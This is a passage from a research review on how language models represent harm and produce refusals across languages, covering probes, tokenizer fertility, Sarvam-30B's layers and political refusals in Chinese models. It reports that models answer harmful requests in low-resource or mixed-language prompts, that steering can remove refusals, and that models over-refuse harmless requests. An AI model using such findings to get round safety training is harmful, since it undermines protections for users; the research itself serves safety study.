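Fertility is the number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. Balani and Panda measured it by dividing the number of tokens in each translated prompt by the number of words in the English original. Qwen2.5's tokenizer produced 8.19 tokens per English word in Telugu and 5.16 in Amharic. If a request is split into many small pieces, the model has to reassemble the request's meaning, and less of the harm signal may reach the last token, where the probe reads it.

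Languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word) tended to lose more, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen2.5 and 0.72 on Aya. Resource tier no longer reliably predicted the fall on either model once the researchers held chrF and fertility constant, and neither did fertility once they held chrF and tier constant. Languages with little training text usually also have high fertility, so data from these nine languages can't separate the two explanations.

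Individual languages fit the fertility explanation less well. Qwen2.5 uses slightly more tokens for Hindi (5.34 per English word) than for Amharic, but its AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Aya uses 8.06 tokens per English word for Amharic, far more than Qwen2.5, yet its AUROC with hard negatives is nearly the same. High fertility alone does not make detection fail, although it could make detection worse where a model is weak in a language.

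### Qwen and Aya, language by language

Aya Expanse is a useful contrast with Qwen2.5 because it was built to be multilingual. Takase and Honda estimate that only about 6% of Qwen2.5's pretraining text is in languages other than English and Chinese. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya Expanse 8B* lists 23 supported languages, including Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic, French and Spanish, but not Telugu, Swahili or Amharic.

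| Language | On Aya's list | Qwen2.5, easy → hard | Aya, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 1.000 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| Spanish | Yes | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.999 → 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 1.000 → 0.981 | 1.000 → 0.990 |
| Arabic | Yes | 1.000 → 0.961 | 0.994 → 0.965 |
| Hindi | Yes | 1.000 → 0.931 | 0.999 → 0.980 |
| Telugu | No | 0.998 → 0.791 | 0.977 → 0.804 |
| Swahili | No | 0.991 → 0.786 | 0.983 → 0.767 |
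| Amharic | No | 0.977 → 0.561 | 0.912 → 0.547 |

The hard-negative scores are easier to compare than the falls from easy to hard scores. Amharic's fall is smaller on Aya (0.365, down from 0.416), but only because its easy score started lower. Its hard score was slightly worse.

All the languages on Aya's list, including Mandarin, have higher hard scores on Aya than on Qwen2.5. The gains are tiny except in Hindi, where the fall in AUROC shrinks from 0.069 on Qwen2.5 to 0.019 on Aya. The three languages missing from the list show no consistent change. Telugu is slightly better on Aya, while Swahili and Amharic are slightly worse. We would expect this pattern if training on a language helps a model recognise harm in that language but not in unrelated ones.

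The list probably reflects pretraining as well as later training. Cohere Labs built Aya Expanse on its pretrained Command models, and *The Art of Asking* (2025) says that one of that family, Command R7B, was pretrained on the same 23 languages. But the model card doesn't give each language's share, so it's impossible to check how much more Hindi was in Aya's pretraining data than in Qwen2.5's. Qwen2.5 also covers more than English and Chinese. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) notes that its predecessor, Qwen2, supports about 30 languages.

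Several other differences between the models could explain the Hindi gain. Aya's tokenizer uses 3.93 Hindi tokens per English word, compared with 5.34 for Qwen2.5's. Aya also had multilingual preference training and safety tuning, according to its model card, which may have taught it to recognise harm in Hindi directly. Balani and Panda give no confidence interval for Hindi, so chance may have contributed too. The comparison offers some support for an effect of the language mix, but nearly all of that support comes from one language.

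### Sorting the failures in Minionese

*Minionese*, a benchmark from July 2026, tries to distinguish the two kinds of failure directly. Its developers took 385 harmful AdvBench prompts and made a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful phrases. For example, "Write a letter inciting violence or harm" became "Write a letter encouraging peace and support". They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

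These pairs are harder to classify than Alpaca prompts because length and sentence structure don't distinguish the harmful version from the harmless one. They are easier than XSTest because the harmless version doesn't contain the alarming word, so a probe that had only learned to detect "violence" would still do well.

*Minionese* trained separate probes in each language, whereas both sides of the main dispute transferred theirs from other languages. Separate probes can detect harm even if a model represents it differently than in English. Their AUROC was at least 0.85 in the top three of four resource tiers, but in the lowest tier it fell towards chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In the third tier (Hindi, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili), models often answered harmful requests even though the probes could detect the harm. *Minionese* calls this subthreshold activation, meaning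 that the harm signal is present but does not push the model far enough towards refusal. It concludes that in the lowest tier the harm signal collapses.

The benchmark's formal classification is less clear-cut. It labels each language and layer "upstream" if the harm signal is too weak, "downstream" if the signal is present but refusal is suppressed, and "mixed" if both signals are weak. Nearly all the results were mixed, a few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. If refusal fails for lack of input, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated in Qwen2.5 (0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama 3.1 (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

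Some of the behavioural results also look doubtful. When the developers converted prompts into Latin letters, Qwen2.5's compliance fell from 75% to 0% in Yoruba and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic. Both languages already use Latin letters, so the conversion should have changed very little.

*Minionese* also tested English prompts in which only the phrase that made them harmful was translated. Llama 3.1 complied with 82% of these prompts when the phrase was in Yoruba. The paper attributes this to confusion about which language the prompt is in, but does not test that explanation. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their probes did little better than chance on mixed-language prompts, and that retraining the harm probe on ten languages did not help. This suggests that probes, at least, often fail to detect the harm in such prompts.

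Li and colleagues also offer a better way to study cases where a model recognises harm but does not refuse. Using English prompts, they trained one probe to recognise harmful requests and another to predict whether the model's answer would be unsafe before it had written anything. When Llama 3.1 refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998 and the probe for unsafe answers gave 0.069. Among harmful requests alone, a probe of the second kind predicted unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.973. Using the same pair of probes in Swahili could show whether a model recognises harm as clearly in the harmful requests it answers as in those it refuses.

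### How far each side's evidence goes

Aziz and colleagues provide the only causal evidence in the dispute. Their intervention made models refuse many more harmful requests in low-resource languages but only slightly more harmless ones, so the models retain something that can be used to refuse selectively. However, they tested it only with harmless requests that were easy to distinguish from harmful ones. In Schwarz's English tests, thresholds set on easy data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in matched pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The intervention could likewise block harmless requests in low-resource languages, such as a question in Swahili about how to kill a Python process.

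Balani and Panda have shown that high scores on easy negatives can't establish that a model recognises harm. Their stronger conclusion, that the representation degrades, needs more evidence because they trained no probe on Swahili or Amharic prompts. A probe trained on English can fail in Swahili even if the model still represents harm there, but in a different way. Schwarz found a similar problem within English. The original probes missed most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, but training on matched pairs recovered it in all three models tested, so the activations did contain it.

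They may also have measured more than harmfulness. They read the last token of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by whether the model will refuse. In English, a model mostly refuses XSTest's unsafe questions and answers the safe ones, so the probe could have learned to predict refusal. Its failure in Amharic would then partly reflect the model failing to act on harm, as Aziz and colleagues argue, rather than failing to recognise it. Aziz and colleagues also take their direction from the last token, but from a middle layer, where the signals for harmfulness and refusal are probably closer together.

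Low scores are just as ambiguous when native speakers have checked the prompts. Oppong and colleagues found that probes trained on English often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe. The model may not recognise the harm, or the probes may give lower scores to all prompts in these languages, including harmless ones.

The two papers tested the same version of Qwen2.5 in eight of the same languages, so their results can be combined.

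| Language | Harmful requests refused | AUROC, easy negatives | AUROC, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With French, Spanish and Mandarin included, the languages rank almost identically by refusal rate and by hard-negative score, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Poor detection of harm and failure to refuse therefore seem more closely linked than the easy scores suggest. The correlation does not show that one causes the other, particularly if the probe was partly detecting refusal rather than harm.

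Models can fail to recognise harm, or recognise it and still not refuse, and the balance between these failures probably differs by language. In Hindi, Qwen2.5 separates harmful from harmless requests well, even with hard negatives, but fails to refuse a third of the harmful ones, so it more likely recognises the harm without acting on it. In Amharic, it refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones and the hard-negative score is close to chance, which suggests that it often does not recognise the harm. Swahili lies between them. If this is right, adding Amharic text to pretraining could help Qwen2.5 recognise harm in Amharic, while better safety training might be enough for Hindi.

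## Sarvam-30B, a model trained for Indian languages

The Indian company Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-30B from scratch for English and ten Indian languages, so the model shows how refusal works in Hindi when developers planned for the language from the start. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced refusal through the model's layers. They found that it detects harm in nearly the same way in all six languages they tested, and they argue that differences between the languages arise later, as it generates its answer. The evidence is fairly strong for shared detection but weaker for the later differences.

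### What Sarvam AI discloses

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes a pretraining corpus of 16 trillion tokens of code, mathematics, web pages, specialist texts and multilingual content. The ten most widely spoken Indian languages received "a substantial portion" of the training budget, but the company gives no percentages. It tuned the final mix to favour reasoning, factual knowledge and software skills. Such material is mostly in English, so English may still have the largest share. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* reports that about a third of the training samples for the company's earlier Sarvam-M were in Indian languages, but the share for Sarvam-30B could be quite different.

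The tokenizer was designed for 22 Indian languages, and Sarvam AI reports that it needs fewer tokens per word in them than other open tokenizers. This makes it less likely that splitting words into many tokens weakens the harm signal in Sarvam-30B, as it may in Qwen2.5 for Telugu and Amharic.

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In most language models, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead holds many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token:

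*feed-forward output = output of an always-active expert + weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs*

The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first have 128 experts, and the router picks six of these for each token. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, 2.4 billion of the 30 billion parameters are active for each token. Researchers can also use this design to compare languages, by checking whether a request in Tamil and the same request in English go to the same experts.

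For safety training, Sarvam AI built a set of examples covering general risks and risks specific to India. It used automated testing to find prompts designed to get around refusal, then added them to the set with safe answers. The company does not say which languages these examples were in. Its description of the reinforcement learning that followed lists mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use, but not safety. The safety examples could therefore be mostly English, as with Llama 2, even though Sarvam AI trained the model for Indian languages.

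### Recognition of harm in the middle layers

Kompella and Mahajan took 100 pairs of prompts from TwinBreak, an existing collection that matches each malicious request with a harmless twin, and tested them in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harmless twins are harder to tell from malicious requests than the everyday instructions used in much of the debate over whether models recognise harm in their weaker languages.

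They first trained a probe to identify which of the six languages a prompt was in. The table shows how its accuracy changed with depth, along with two other measurements explained below.

| | Early layers | Layer 11 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the language probe (chance is 17%) | 99.6% (layer 1) | 40% | 96% |
| Overlap between the experts linked to harm in English and in Indian languages | – | 0.43 | 0.03 |
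| Size of the difference between refusing and complying | 2.2 (layer 4) | 13.7 | 81.7 |

At layer 11 the probe still identified the language correctly more than twice as often as chance, so the middle layers retained some information about it. But the probe was much less accurate there than at either end of the network.

In the same layer, the harmful-minus-harmless directions were nearly the same across languages, with an average cosine of 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. Resampling the prompts changed these figures by about 0.01. Tamil and Malayalam belong to a different language family from Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, and all five use different scripts, so shared ancestry or a shared script can't explain the match.

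These cosines also allow a test that many of the earlier studies did not report. If recognition of harm were English-anchored, two Indian languages should have a cosine of only about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The measured 0.95 is much higher, so their deviations from English must themselves be alike, with a cosine of

*(0.95 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.74*

So the Indian languages share something that they do not share with English. It may have little to do with harm, because the Indian-language prompts were all translations and the English ones were not. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that English differed from a group of translated languages in Qwen2.5, which was probably trained on far less Indian-language text. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the model recognises harm in Hindi only by way of English.

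English did have a stronger signal. Its direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, so the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was only 59% to 67% as wide in those languages. A probe for harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. The narrower gap could leave many Indian-language requests below the threshold for refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan call this a head start for English, yet conclude that the safety gap "is not a failure to detect harm". That is true in the sense that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in every language, but weaker detection could still be a cause of the gap, as Aziz and colleagues proposed for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

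### Refusal in the late layers

Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model, so it writes a chain of thought before its answer. Kompella and Mahajan looked for what changes when it refuses. They took activations from the point in the output where the model gives its verdict and subtracted the average for compliant answers from the average for refusals.

The resulting direction was almost at a right angle to the harm direction. Averaged over languages, the cosine between them was at most 0.10 in any layer, and at layer 11 it ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. The difference between refusing and complying was small in the early layers and grew steadily (last row of the table). Kompella and Mahajan conclude that recognising harm and producing a refusal happen in different layers and along different directions. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness and refusal were separate in other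 models.

Two features of the measurement exaggerate the contrast. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, and Kompella and Mahajan describe layer 18 as an outlier in length, so some of the growth from 2.2 to 81.7 would appear in any comparison. The harm direction also comes from the prompt, while the refusal direction comes from a point after the model has written its reasoning, so part of the angle between them may reflect this difference in position.

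The harm signal also predicts refusal better than the right angle suggests. At layer 9, refused and answered prompts differed along the harm direction by 0.95 standard deviations. If both groups have a bell-shaped spread, a random refused prompt would score above a random answered one about 75% of the time. (The figure would be inflated if the answered group included harmless prompts, and the paper doesn't specify.)

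Kompella and Mahajan then tested whether the harm direction causes refusal. They took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the direction at layer 10 for every token it generated. The model refused 65% of them, with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%, which corresponds to only about 40 requests across five languages. It refused 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. In a separate comparison of layers, adding the harm direction worked best at layer 8, where it turned 93% of the answers into refusals, compared with 29% at layer 14.

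The late direction mostly failed the same test, producing at most one refusal in five attempts. By that standard, the name "refusal direction", which Kompella and Mahajan give to the late direction, fits the harm direction better. The late direction may only reflect that a refusal is under way.

To support the claim that refusal builds up during writing, they also added the harm direction only once. This made a refusal word about five times as likely at layer 10 (an increase of 1.70 in the natural logarithm of its probability). The increase was 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, and by the output it had become a decrease of 1.31. The paper describes the effect as fading within about two layers, but most of it remained at layer 12.

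This argument is weaker than it looks. Without any push, the refusal word's probability at the output was about 2 in 10¹⁷, which suggests it was measured at a position where a refusal would be out of place, perhaps before the model had begun its reasoning. Also, one test tracked the probability of a single word, while the other judged finished answers. A fairer test would push the model once, let it finish, and judge the answer.

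Two methods of tracing the refusal word's probability back through the network both gave the largest contributions to the last layers. In those layers, some of the experts raise the probability of a refusal while attention lowers it. Kompella and Mahajan found the same general pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. They tested that model without written reasoning, so their result cannot confirm that refusal builds up over the course of an answer.

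### Do the languages use different experts to refuse?

For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. At layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian-language list. Six shared experts give a Jaccard overlap of 6/14 = 0.43, while two random lists of ten from 128 experts would average about 0.04. At layer 18, the last layer, the English list shared only zero to two experts with each of the others, which is no better than chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this divergence is why refusal can fail in one language and work in another.

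A simpler possibility is that harmfulness no longer has much influence on the router in the last layer. The ten highest correlations there would then be mostly noise, and the lists would not match even if two languages refused through the same experts. The kind of harm, rather than its presence, still produced an overlap of 0.12 in that layer, about three times chance. Part of the late push towards refusal also came from the expert that is active for every token, which all languages share by design. A more direct test would compare the experts the model uses while writing refusals in Hindi and English.

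The pattern is also weak evidence about the effect of the language mix, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose pretraining text is probably almost all English and Chinese, the overlap peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance in the late layers too. The separation by language in the late layers does not seem to depend on a large share of Indian-language text.

### English in a model built for Indian languages

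Kompella and Mahajan report refusal rates by language for Qwen3-30B-A3B but not for Sarvam-30B. Qwen complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. They found that Sarvam-30B also answered some harmful requests in each Indian language, but without its rates we can't tell whether its language mix made the gap between English and the Indian languages any smaller than Qwen's.

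Outside safety, Sarvam-30B also does better in English. On *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about India, it answered 48.7% of questions correctly in English and fewer in every Indian language, with a low of 33.2% in Tamil. Gemma 4 31B, which has more active parameters, scored higher in every language and did best in Hindi (66.9%), ahead of English (62.2%). A general-purpose model can therefore depend less on English, at least for facts, than one built for Indian languages.

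Sarvam-30B also appears to reason in English when prompted in other languages. In its written reasoning on Indian-language prompts, 90% to 95% of the characters were basic Latin. That count alone can't distinguish English from Hindi written in Latin letters, which Sarvam AI also trained the model to handle. But the logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. The lens has its own bias, since *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) found that, on knowledge questions, adjusting it for each language gave a better reading of the intermediate layers of Sarvam-1, a smaller predecessor.

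If the model does weigh requests in English, recognition of harm could be shared across languages while the decision to refuse still depends partly on English. The language of the reasoning examples could explain this as easily as the pretraining mix could. The case also doesn't show that broad language coverage creates shared recognition, because Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions across languages in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which were trained mostly on English text.

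### Apertus and EuroLLM

Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, has the broadest language mix of any model discussed here. Its first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025) reports scores for how well the model handles harmful content in 12 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Serbian. For crime-related content, the best and worst languages differ by less than six points, and English has no large advantage. These scores measure behaviour rather than where it sits inside the model, and most of the 12 languages have plenty of text.

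*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of the model's internals, but none compares refusal across languages. In the closest study, which was about translation, suppressing the direction for a high-resource language made translation worse in related languages with less text, such as Galician and Afrikaans. Suppressing the directions for those languages had almost no effect on the high-resource one. Ivanova's refusal directions for English and Tajik showed a similar asymmetry in Qwen2.5. In Apertus, however, the lower-resource languages depend on languages related to them, so a model trained on a broad mix might have several regional languages that others depend on.

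There appears to be no published study of refusal inside EuroLLM, a model built for European languages. *Schützen* (2026) tested the behaviour of EuroLLM and 14 other models on about 8,000 prompts in Bulgarian and German. EuroLLM did best on prompts about risks specific to Germany. All 15 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, so any effect of the language mix would be hard to detect.

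### What a comparison model would need

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a poor control for Sarvam-30B. Both are mixture-of-experts models of similar size, but they differ in their corpora, tokenizers, depth and safety training. A proper comparison would repeat the design that Harrasse and colleagues used for their small models, but at a size where refusal can be studied. It could train versions with, for example, 5%, 33% and 60% of the text in Indian languages. The versions should share a tokenizer and safety examples, and reason in the same language.

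Apertus may be the easiest place to start, because its developers publish the training data, the recipes and the model after each stage. Researchers could continue pretraining one of its early versions on two different language mixes, then repeat the published later stages on both. Those stages would have to match exactly. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after learning from examples, and 81.5% after the preference training that followed, so a small difference in the preference training could hide the effect of the language mix.

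The measurements should include refusal rates in each language on prompts written by native speakers, and a test of whether the harm direction from one language produces refusals in another. If the language mix sets the strength of the harm signal, the Hindi and Tamil directions should grow towards the length of the English one as those languages' share of the training text rises, and refusal rates should become more even across languages. If the directions reach equal length and the model still refuses harmful requests less often in Hindi, the cause must be in a later step, such as how the model turns its reasoning into a Hindi answer.

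## English and Chinese compared in models with different shares of Chinese data

If a language's share of the pretraining corpus determines how well safety works in that language, safety in Chinese should work better relative to English in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese makes up 16.2% of Qwen2.5's corpus and 2.6% of Llama 3.1's, and Google describes Gemma 2's as primarily English. Refusal rates partly fit this prediction, but most measurements of the models' internals do not. Chinese models refuse to discuss some political topics, and those refusals seem to depend more on later training than on how much Chinese the corpus contains.

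### Refusal and separation in three models

The figures in the table come from the PolyRefuse tests by Wang and colleagues. A higher silhouette score means the model separates harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly.

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate, English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Compliance rate, Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Chinese rate minus English rate | 10.0 points | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
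| Chinese rate divided by English rate | 6.3 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Silhouette score, English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| Silhouette score, Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Chinese score divided by English score | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

For Qwen2.5, the ratio in the last row is

*0.196 / 0.389 = 0.50*

Qwen2.5's ratio is barely above Llama 3.1's and far below Gemma 2's, but it should be the highest if Chinese text in the corpus improved the separation of Chinese prompts. Chinese also has the lowest silhouette score of the five languages that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5, below even Yoruba. However, the Yoruba results suggest that the score is a poor guide to refusal.

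Refusal rates fit the prediction better. Llama 3.1 answered 6.3 times as many harmful requests in Chinese as in English, while Qwen2.5 answered only 1.6 times as many. But Qwen2.5's ratio is low mainly because it answers more harmful requests in English than the other two models do, and its Chinese compliance rate is also the highest of the three. Gemma 2 has the smallest gap in percentage points but the largest ratio, which is calculated from about two answered prompts in English and 18 in Chinese.

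The English prompts are originals and the Chinese ones are translations, so it is fairer to compare Chinese with other translated languages. Ranked from lowest compliance rate to highest, Chinese comes 8th of 14 languages in Qwen2.5, 9th in Gemma 2 and 11th in Llama 3.1, a small difference in the predicted direction. But Qwen2.5 refused more reliably in Spanish, Italian, Russian, French, Polish and German than in Chinese, although all languages other than English and Chinese are estimated to make up only about 6% of its corpus. These six European languages may benefit from being related to English, much as Belarusian seems to benefit from Russian.

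In Balani and Panda's hard-negative test, Chinese also trails some languages with less pretraining text. The probe's AUROC in Qwen2.5 was 0.964 in Mandarin, lower than in French, Spanish or Vietnamese. Translation may have contributed, because the Mandarin prompts matched the originals less closely than the other three when translated back into English. In Aya Expanse, the Mandarin score was 0.974, but comparing the two models gives only weak evidence about the effect of the language mix. The difference of 0.010 is about one standard error with 450 prompts, and Aya's model card gives no share for Chinese.

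### How much the gap depends on the test

The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 answered in four tests. The gap between English and Chinese varies widely from test to test.

| Test | English | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x, judged by GPT-4o | 5.6% | 4.0% | −1.5 points |
| MultiJail, judged by GPT-4o | 9.8% | 11.7% | 1.9 points |
| PolyRefuse, judged by WildGuard | 1.9% | 11.9% | 10.0 points |
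| MultiJail, judged by three other models | 12.2% | 28.5% | 16.3 points |

On AdvBench-x, Zhang and colleagues found Llama 3.1 slightly safer in Chinese than in English, by about eight of 520 prompts. PolyRefuse draws on the same English collection, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain why the gap changed. The difference in judges may matter more. GPT-4o checked whether an answer fulfilled the malicious request, while WildGuard checked only whether it was a refusal, so an evasive but harmless Chinese answer could count as compliance under WildGuard but not under GPT-4o.

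Using the same model and the MultiJail benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 1.9 points, whereas Upadhyaya and Sikdar found one of 16.3. The 5-point difference between the gaps in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 is small compared with that disagreement. Showing that Chinese safety is relatively stronger in Qwen2.5 would require testing both models on the same prompts and scoring both with the same several judges.

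### Chinese safety signals inside Qwen

There is only weak evidence that training on more Chinese text made Chinese a second anchor for safety in Qwen, alongside English. In Qwen2.5's late layers, the safety features for Chinese group with those for Arabic, Russian, Indonesian and Vietnamese, while those for English are separate. English is also separate in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so this separation does not seem to depend on the share of Chinese in the training data.

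Upadhyaya and Sikdar found these features at much closer depths in English and Chinese in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, but that closeness is not specific to Chinese. In Qwen2.5, the features that best predict a harmful answer peak at layer 21 in English and layer 24 in Chinese, and those that best predict a safe answer peak at layer 25 in both. The Chinese peaks come 12 and 8 layers after the English ones in Llama 3.1, and 12 and 5 layers before them in Gemma 2. We would expect this pattern if more Chinese text brought the two languages together, but all eight languages in Qwen2.5 peak between layers 21 and 27, including Hindi, which probably has a tiny share of the corpus.

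Safety neurons give a similarly weak signal. The overlap figures that Zhang and colleagues report suggest that the Chinese set of safety neurons is larger than the English set by about 7% in Qwen3, 12% in Gemma 2 and 13% in Llama 3.1. This order fits the models' expected shares of Chinese data, but it depends on differences of less than one percentage point in the overlaps. It also reflects only the sizes of the sets, which could be equal even if the sets contained entirely different neurons.

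Chinese does not need a large share of the corpus to yield a refusal direction that works in other languages, since the Chinese direction also transferred in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

### Political topics and dangerous requests

Models from Chinese companies also refuse some questions that don't ask for dangerous help, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. If political and safety refusals use the same mechanism, political censorship could affect safety measurements in these models. Political refusals also help test where refusal comes from, because developers in different countries have very different reasons to train for them.

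*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compares internal directions for political and dangerous content in five models. The political direction came from 24 politically sensitive and 24 ordinary prompts, and the safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions at three depths.

| Layers | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | Yi-1.5 | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | GLM-4 (Zhipu) |
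|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 15 to 18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 26 to 30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

In four of the models, the directions are almost at right angles throughout. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a cosine of 0.93 at layer 6, but this fell to 0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.30) when Frank used political prompts on a wider range of topics. Yi-1.5 had a cosine of 0.83 with only eight pairs of prompts for the safety direction, but the similarity disappeared with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

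These angles show that the models represent political sensitivity and harmfulness differently, but not that the models refuse by different means, because Frank grouped the prompts by topic rather than by whether the model refused them. Two topics could have unrelated directions and still lead to the same refusal mechanism. Frank suggests that this happens in Qwen3, where political refusals also depended on the safety direction. That dependence may be only partial, because in the paper's breakdown 35% of Qwen3's answers were still refusals after the safety direction was disabled, averaged over several strengths.

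In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) provide better evidence that refusal of political questions can be separated from refusal of harmful requests. They studied Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, and compared prompts on sensitive Chinese politics that it refused with general questions that it answered. One of their training sets used 579 sensitive prompts and 562 ordinary questions about China, so the contrast was not simply between China and other subjects. A judge model scored sampled answers from −1 for compliance to 1 for refusal, counting state-aligned answers and changes of subject as refusals. The resulting signal was strongest in the deeper layers and spread over many dimensions. When García-Ferrero and colleagues weakened this signal, the model stopped refusing political questions but still refused harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard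 English benchmark.

Frank also found a cosine similarity of only 0.004 between the political directions in Qwen3 and GLM-4, and concluded that the two models had learned independent representations of the same concept. This does not follow, because the cosine similarity between directions from separately trained models means little unless researchers first align the models' coordinates, as Mukherjee and colleagues did.

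### Where political refusals begin

Refusal may begin earlier than the deeper layers that carry its strongest signal. A second study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for where refusal starts in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each attention step has several heads, units that separately select which earlier tokens to draw on. Frank compared 120 politically sensitive prompts with matched controls and identified one head in layer 17, out of ten candidates, as the most likely trigger. This head attends mainly to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts, but it attends to punctuation in controls with the same sentence structure. Heads in layers 22 and 23 then strengthen the signal.

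The trigger head's own effect is small. When Frank swapped its activation between a sensitive prompt and its control, the measured gap between the two prompts changed by about 1%. The combined effect was still about 70 times the average expected by chance, and five of the six later heads Frank tested contributed less to refusal without the trigger. Feed-forward layers also contributed about 23% of the direct signal, so no single head contains the refusal policy.

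Frank found the same order of events for dangerous requests in Phi-4-mini and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a trigger in layer 13 of each. This suggests that political and safety refusals can have similar structures. But the political test used a different model, so these results cannot show whether any model uses the same heads for both. Running both tests in Qwen3 would show whether it does.

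The Qwen3 experiment may also have located something quite specific. Across 15 political categories, the model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen Square.

DeepSeek's reasoning models sometimes leave their reasoning section empty, which is another signal associated with political topics. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured how often this happened in smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models to imitate R1. The 7-billion-parameter version skipped its reasoning on 75% of politically sensitive prompts, 5% of harmful ones and 2% of harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans found a direction that predicts this behaviour, separate from the one they computed for refusal.

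An empty reasoning section is more a sign of political refusal than a cause of it. In the same model, 97% of political refusals came with skipped reasoning, but the model also skipped its reasoning on many sensitive prompts that it answered, often in line with the government's position. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused only 3 of 100 queries when forced to skip its reasoning.

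### The language of the prompt

The political directions above seem to come from English prompts only, and none of these studies compares them with directions from Chinese prompts. The evidence on prompt language is about behaviour. Frank asked models 32 politically sensitive questions in English and 16 in Chinese. A judge model also rated the Chinese answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (the Communist Party's position).

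| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Rating in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 and 9 billion) | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0% | 6.2% | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |

Several models refused more often in Chinese, but 18.8% is only three of 16 prompts, and another table in the paper lists four of 16 for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini. The Chinese prompts are all accusatory or provocative, while half of the English prompts are milder. This difference could exaggerate the increase in Qwen3's refusals, but it can't explain the increase in models that refused nothing in English, because the English set included provocative questions too.

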